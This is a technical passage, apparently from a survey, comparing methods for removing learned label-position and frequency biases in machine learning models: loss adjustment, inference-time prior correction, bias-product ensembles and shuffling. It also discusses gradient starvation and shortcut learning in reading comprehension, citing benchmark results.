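Adjusting the loss during training worked slightly better on all four datasets. When the researchers chose the best strength for the late correction, it did better on CIFAR-10-LT, with an error rate of 19.1%, but still did worse on the other three. So late removal has no general advantage, and Hu and colleagues' result needs an explanation specific to shuffling or to ranked lists.

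Menon and colleagues warn against using both versions together, because that would correct for the same preference twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested a similar combination on CIFAR-100-LT. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced sampling alone, 47.2% with only an adjustment for category frequencies, and 45.0% with both. On the common categories, accuracy fell to 48.7% with both, from more than 62% with either method alone.

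An evaluator can avoid this by dividing out the trained model's own preference, as PriDe does, instead of the frequencies in its training data. Bhat and colleagues did this with networks whose training had already included an adjustment. One network's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8% on a very uneven version of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the same method gained only 0.2 points, and on iNaturalist six published methods gained between 0.4 and 1.7 points. These results support the idea that early removal can leave a preference that late removal can correct, although here the preference probably came from the uneven training data and not from an earlier phase of training.

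Some leftover preferences are harder to remove than others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which developers use to score answers when training other models. The researchers found and removed patterns in each model's internal activity that represented the position of the chosen answer. On multiple-choice maths questions, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for a DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for a small Qwen model.

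### A separate component that absorbs the preference

Developers can also keep the original order in training without letting the main model learn the preference. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, pair the main model with a simple one that knows only the bias. Their basic method multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

combined probability ∝ main model's probability × bias model's probability

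Training adjusts the main model to make its combined probability with the bias model accurate. At inference, the developer uses the main model alone.

On WSJ, the bias model could be the training frequencies, which give A 75.5%. If the main model has no information about a blank and gives each of the five options 20%, the combined prediction still gives A 75.5%. Training therefore doesn't reward the main model for preferring A, so it can specialise in content. With these fixed frequencies, the method is the same calculation as Menon and colleagues' adjusted loss.

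This method, which Hu and colleagues didn't try, would be a good test of the safe-default explanation. The combined model has the default throughout training, and the questions keep their ranked order. If either of these is why late correction works better, this method should match it and beat shuffling.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, once the right answer is known, the bias reveals nothing more about the rest of the question. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this condition doesn't hold. They took pairs of sentences that a model had to sort into three categories and added a symbol that usually indicated the correct category. In a fifth of the examples the symbol was random, and a second symbol showed whether it was. The main model learned to cancel out the bias model when the symbol was random. Tested without the bias model, it gave the category suggested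 by the random symbol an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the 33% expected from an unbiased model.

In their remedy, learned mixing, the main model sets the bias model's weight for each example. It reduced that weight to almost zero when the symbol was random, and the average probability became 34.5%. A ranked list could also need a weight that varies by example, because a recogniser's top candidate may be more reliable in a quiet recording than in a noisy one.

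Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) made a direct comparison with shuffling in *Look at the First Sentence*, though for positions in a passage instead of answer labels. They used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a short passage. They trained three models on the 28,263 questions with answers in the first sentence, then tested them on questions with answers anywhere in the passage. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the words of the predicted and correct answers overlap.

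| Training method | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| With a bias component at fixed weight | 28.4 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| With a bias component and learned mixing | 62.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| With the passage's sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| Same number of randomly chosen questions | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

Shuffling matched or beat the bias component for all three models. Ko and colleagues still object to shuffling because a model can't learn to combine information from several sentences if their order is scrambled. This objection is similar to the one about losing ranking information in speech. The bias component matters only when answer positions are very uneven. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, whose answers are spread through the passages, scored 88.6 without the component and between 88.4 and 88.9 with it.

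### When a shortcut crowds out content

The main argument against late removal is that a model may learn to prefer one label instead of learning the content. Dividing out the label prior at inference can't supply an ability the model never acquired.

The arithmetic behind the safe-default explanation also supports this objection. A model that gives A a probability of 75.5% on WSJ gets most of its training questions right without using their content, so it learns little from them. The average push per blank falls by about half, from 0.80 to 0.41, even though the exceptions supply a larger share of it.

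*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this effect gradient starvation. Frequent features, which a network learns quickly, reduce the training signal for rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that this happens in a simplified mathematical model of a network. It also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows. Once it does, training doesn't push it to learn chess, so it would be unable to play if the arrows were later removed.

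The paper also shows the effect with coloured digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour matched the answer in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The researchers also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a network using only the digits' shapes could score at most 75%.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7% |
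| Penalty on large output scores | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.0% |

The penalised network still learned to use colour, but with less confidence, and it also learned the shapes. A developer may therefore be able to keep an informative cue in training without preventing the model from learning others.

In this experiment, the shortcut predicted the training labels better than the content did. In the speech task, by contrast, always answering A is right about three quarters of the time, and a model that uses the content can do much better. The shortcut also remains useful in a ranked list after training. *Gradient Starvation* notes that the effect can even help in such cases, by stopping a network from fitting weak patterns that don't generalise.

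Reading comprehension models readily learn to use the position of an answer. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models on questions that three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, and looking for the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. The models relied most on the first sentence, and they learned to do so within the first several hundred training steps.

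The researchers also measured how easy each shortcut made the task by counting the bits needed to encode the answers as a model learned to predict them. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, BERT needed 6,280 bits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked and about 12,000 when only one of the other shortcuts worked. This supports Hu and colleagues' suggestion that a positional default makes a task easier, but an easier task doesn't necessarily teach a model more about content.

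The share of counterexamples in the training data matters too. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), models trained mostly on questions with a shortcut answered almost all such questions correctly but failed on the harder ones. Shinoda and colleagues found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer counterexamples a model needs before it performs about equally well with and without the shortcut. The speech collections contained many counterexamples, with 20% to 26% of training labels not being A.

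The preference for A did not completely crowd out learning about content in Hu and colleagues' model. If the model had learned only to prefer A, dividing out that preference would have left nearly equal probabilities for the five options and an accuracy of about 20%. The corrected model scored at least 84.5% on every collection. Some of this ability probably came from earlier training, because fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. The model may still have learned less about content than it would have from shuffled options.

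The risk is greater when the training data contain few or no exceptions. Ko and colleagues trained a BERT model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence. It scored 85.8 on test questions of that kind and 12.1 on the rest. A model trained on the same questions with the sentences shuffled scored 81.9 overall, so the questions contained enough information for a model to learn to read. If A were correct for every training question, an estimated prior could measure the model's preference for A, but nothing in training would have required the model to learn when another answer is right.
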